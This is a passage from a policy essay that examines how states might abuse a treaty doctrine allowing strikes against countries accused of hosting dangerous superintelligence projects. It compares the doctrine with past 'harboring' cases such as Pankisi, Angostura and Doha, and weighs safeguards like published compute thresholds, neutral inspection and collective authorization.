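Economic measures are easier to abuse because they carry less risk. MIRI wants import bans partly so that companies in the coalition don't lose business to foreign competitors that cut corners on safety. The same bans would also protect those companies from foreign competitors that were safe but cheaper.

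The draft forbids members to use protective actions as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military goals. It does not mention holding back a competitor's AI industry, which may be the strongest temptation. The requirement that members act only to prevent superintelligence arguably covers this, but the presumption would make it easy for members to claim they had met that requirement.

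The coalition's Executive Council would review each protective action afterward. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. That council would have decided most matters by majority, so it could have ruled against a great power.

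Neither version requires a state to get permission before attacking. Under the later version, the United States or China could veto an inspection but not a strike. An inspection should be harder to block than a strike, because it is less dangerous and might show that a strike is unnecessary.

### A rival accuses a small host

Suppose an American company runs a data center with 10,000 H100 chips in a small, rich country. A rival of the United States announces that the company is training superintelligence there, cites secret intelligence, and gives the host government three days to shut the site down.

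The accusation might be plausible. Companies often put data centers near their users to give them quick answers, but training can happen almost anywhere, as Brookings notes. Agreements that President Trump announced in May 2025 would put advanced AI clusters in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The site in this example could exceed the draft's cap in a little over two days, though its owner might truthfully answer that it had never done so.

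The host would have no good options. Closing the data center would break contracts and might lead the United States to withdraw its protection. Letting in the rival's engineers would expose the company's secrets, and the United States might forbid it. Under the "unwilling or unable" test, the rival would call the host unwilling if it refused, and unable if it admitted that it did not know what the chips were doing.

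The rival's actual motive might be to drive American companies out of the region, or to hurt the United States somewhere within reach. Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf in 2026 without alleging that their AI was dangerous, so some states would evidently attack such targets even without the doctrine, but it would give them a more respectable justification.

The rival's choice of target would help show whether it was acting out of fear of superintelligence. If the same company was training much larger models in the United States, a rival with that fear should have been more worried about those. Colombia, too, struck the host it could reach rather than the one more at fault. If the rival refused an offer of neutral inspection, or accepted and then made a new demand, it probably cared about something other than training.

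### A state accuses the United States

A second hypothetical claimant writes to the Security Council that the United States is harboring companies that endanger humanity. It could take much of its evidence from the companies. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If engineers at these companies then warned that they could not control their newest model, the claimant could cite them as witnesses. The claimant would argue that the US government knew about the danger and was unwilling to stop it.

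This claim would have stronger factual support than many of the harboring claims states have made. Georgia played down the number of fighters in the Pankisi Gorge, and Syria denied that Israel had hit a training camp. By contrast, several AI companies openly say they want to build AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, so the claimant would hardly need the draft's presumption.

The legal argument would be much weaker. An executive's estimate of a risk is not evidence of an actual or imminent armed attack, and employees who ask their own government for stricter rules have not endorsed foreign sabotage. The claimant would also be quoting only the most alarming estimates, while other experts put the risk far lower.

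The best test of whether a state was invoking the doctrine sincerely would be whether it accepted the same limits itself. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A demand from China that only the United States stop would therefore look like an attempt to win the race. A small country with no AI industry would be much more believable, but it could do very little to coerce the United States.

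Even a failed accusation could discourage whistleblowers, whom the doctrine would rely on for evidence. If foreign governments cited employees' warnings to justify sabotage, the US government would have a reason to treat those employees as security risks. Scher and colleagues instead want protected channels and asylum for whistleblowers, because satellites and spies may miss a secret project.

The American reply would also depend on whether the United States had already used the doctrine against another country. If so, it would be in Pakistan's position and would have to argue that its own companies were safe rather than reject the doctrine.

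### Reasons to expect copying

An accusation of hosting dangerous AI would fit many countries, because many host data centers or want to, while relatively few shelter armed groups. The accuser could also benefit from an attack even if the accusation was false. Whereas bombing an empty camp achieves little beyond sending a message, destroying a competitor's chips sets back that country's economy and perhaps its armed forces.

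The language would probably spread quickly. Within about a year of the first Bush speeches, Russia was using September 11 to justify threats against Georgia. Hu responded to Stokes within days, proposing that China answer any strike on its data centers by hitting American bases and American data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and then targets in the United States. He also hoped that Chinese research organizations would publish matching proposals. Hu was proposing retaliation, not making a harboring claim, but some of those American data centers would be in third countries, which would become targets for hosting them.

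A precedent might also matter more for AI than it did for terrorism. Most states that invoked the harboring doctrine after 2001 were already fighting the groups they struck, but no state has a long history of raiding foreign data centers because it thought the AI was dangerous. The world's reaction to the first such attack could affect whether there was a second.

### Reasons to doubt it

Most of the world's advanced AI is in the United States and China, and both have nuclear weapons. 蕃新聞 reports that William Hartung, an arms analyst at the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, called striking Chinese data centers extremely reckless. Stokes himself acknowledged that such a strike could lead to full-scale war. Hu wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible to make one unthinkable.

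Under the earlier decision rule, the military losses from attacking a host like that would outweigh almost any benefit, even if other governments barely objected. But this protects only hosts that can retaliate or have a reliable protector. Claimants would therefore be more likely to target weaker countries, where the most dangerous AI is least likely to be.

Governments may also prefer to act secretly. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) reports Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks on a rival's AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which makes tampering hard to detect. A state that ruined a training run undetected would have no reason to publish a legal justification, so other states might copy the sabotage but would have no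 public claim to cite.

Self-interest could also keep governments from endorsing an AI version of the doctrine. Most risked little by supporting the war against the Taliban, because few wanted to shelter al-Qaeda. Many more want advanced AI, and other states could use the rule against them. In August 2026, China was calling for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty", which would be awkward to reconcile with bombing another country's data center. However, similar inconsistencies have not kept India or Pakistan from using the harboring doctrine.

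It therefore seems likely that other states will copy the doctrine's wording. Secret sabotage may happen with or without a doctrine, and open attacks seem plausible mainly against weak host states.

### Testing possible limits on three earlier cases

Five limits might make an AI harboring doctrine harder to abuse. The table gives a rough judgment of what each limit did, or would have done, in the Pankisi Gorge, at the FARC camp at Angostura in Ecuador, and in Doha.

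| Limit | Pankisi, 2002 | Angostura, 2008 | Doha, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Little; armed camps would exceed any sensible limit | Little, for the same reason | Useful; the dispute was about what counts as harboring |
| Shared evidence | Useful; the claim about September 11 plotters was thin | Limited; Colombia had sent 16 alerts | Little; everyone knew who lived there |
| Neutral inspection | Useful if it had come earlier | Useful before the raid; investigators came nine days after it | Little; there was no hidden site |
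| Collective authorization | Would have ruled out Russian strikes | Would probably have let Reyes escape | Would have ruled out the strike |
| Ban on unilateral force | Already existed; Russia denied its strikes | Already existed in a strict form; Colombia apologized | Already existed; Israel expressed regret |

Published thresholds should be easier to write for AI than for terrorism, because the compute used to train a model can be measured more readily than a state's sheltering of terrorists. They would also expose selective accusations. If 30 models were over the limit and a state invoking the doctrine objected to only one, other governments could ask why. But a threshold is useful only if it separates dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and a cap far below the compute needed to train GPT-4 doesn't do that.

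Sharing evidence would have helped both sides in the dispute over Pankisi. It would have embarrassed Putin over the September 11 plotters and Georgia over the number of fighters. With AI, the claimant might lose more by sharing. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A government that revealed what it had learned that way might lose its access. It could show the evidence privately to a few countries with no stake in the dispute, though there may not be many such countries when the dispute is about AI.

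Neutral inspection looks more promising for data centers than it was for guerrillas. Many of the fighters had left the gorge before Georgia offered to admit inspectors. Ten thousand chips are harder to move, but their operator can stop a training run in minutes, so continuous monitoring would be much better than a visit on 24 hours' notice. The earlier MIRI draft suggests tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work elsewhere to check that the results match. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that AI systems could inspect code on-site and report only whether anyone was building a destabilizing model.

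The inspectors would also have to be neutral. In the later MIRI draft, the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China unfiltered, so a small host would have good reason to fear for its tenants' secrets. It could more easily trust inspectors who answered to a wider group of states and reported only whether the site had broken the rules.

Requiring collective authorization would have prevented the most abuse in these cases. The United States opposed Russian action in Georgia and could have vetoed it in the Security Council, and all fifteen Council members agreed to condemn the strike on Doha. The drawback is clearest at Angostura, where the bombs fell within two hours of the tip about Reyes, too soon for any council to vote. With AI, a council would usually have more time, because a large data center takes months or years to build, even if the final training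 run takes a weekend.

On a council of two, the United States and China would each block action against themselves and their friends. They could also agree to suppress everyone else's AI and keep the profits, and neither could then accuse the other of using a pretext. The 15-member council would reduce both dangers, but Scher and colleagues gave power to the two leading states because they thought an agreement had to reflect geopolitical realities. They are probably right that neither state would let a majority of other countries decide when it could act.

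A ban on unilateral force did not prevent any of the three operations, but it did add to the consequences for the states that carried them out, most obviously Colombia, which had to apologize. Scher and colleagues would deliberately weaken the ban. They argue that states will act against superintelligence even if a treaty forbids it, that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that writing the threat down lets states attach conditions to it. The argument is serious because a promise never to use force might encourage a reckless government to keep going.

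But most of the conditions would depend on a review after the attack, and the attacker might be able to block that review. Members would promise in advance not to treat measured protective actions as aggression or retaliate with sanctions. That would reduce the diplomatic consequences for the attacker, whether or not its claim was honest.

A better compromise would be to let individual states use export controls and sanctions but require a vote before any physical attack. Under that rule, Israel could have pressed Qatar to expel Hamas's leaders but could not lawfully have bombed them during negotiations. The rule might also give a real superintelligence project time to finish while governments argued. People who think such a project would almost certainly kill everyone will find that delay unacceptable, but those who think false accusations are much more likely than real projects, and that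 some of those accusations would start wars, will think the risk is worth taking.
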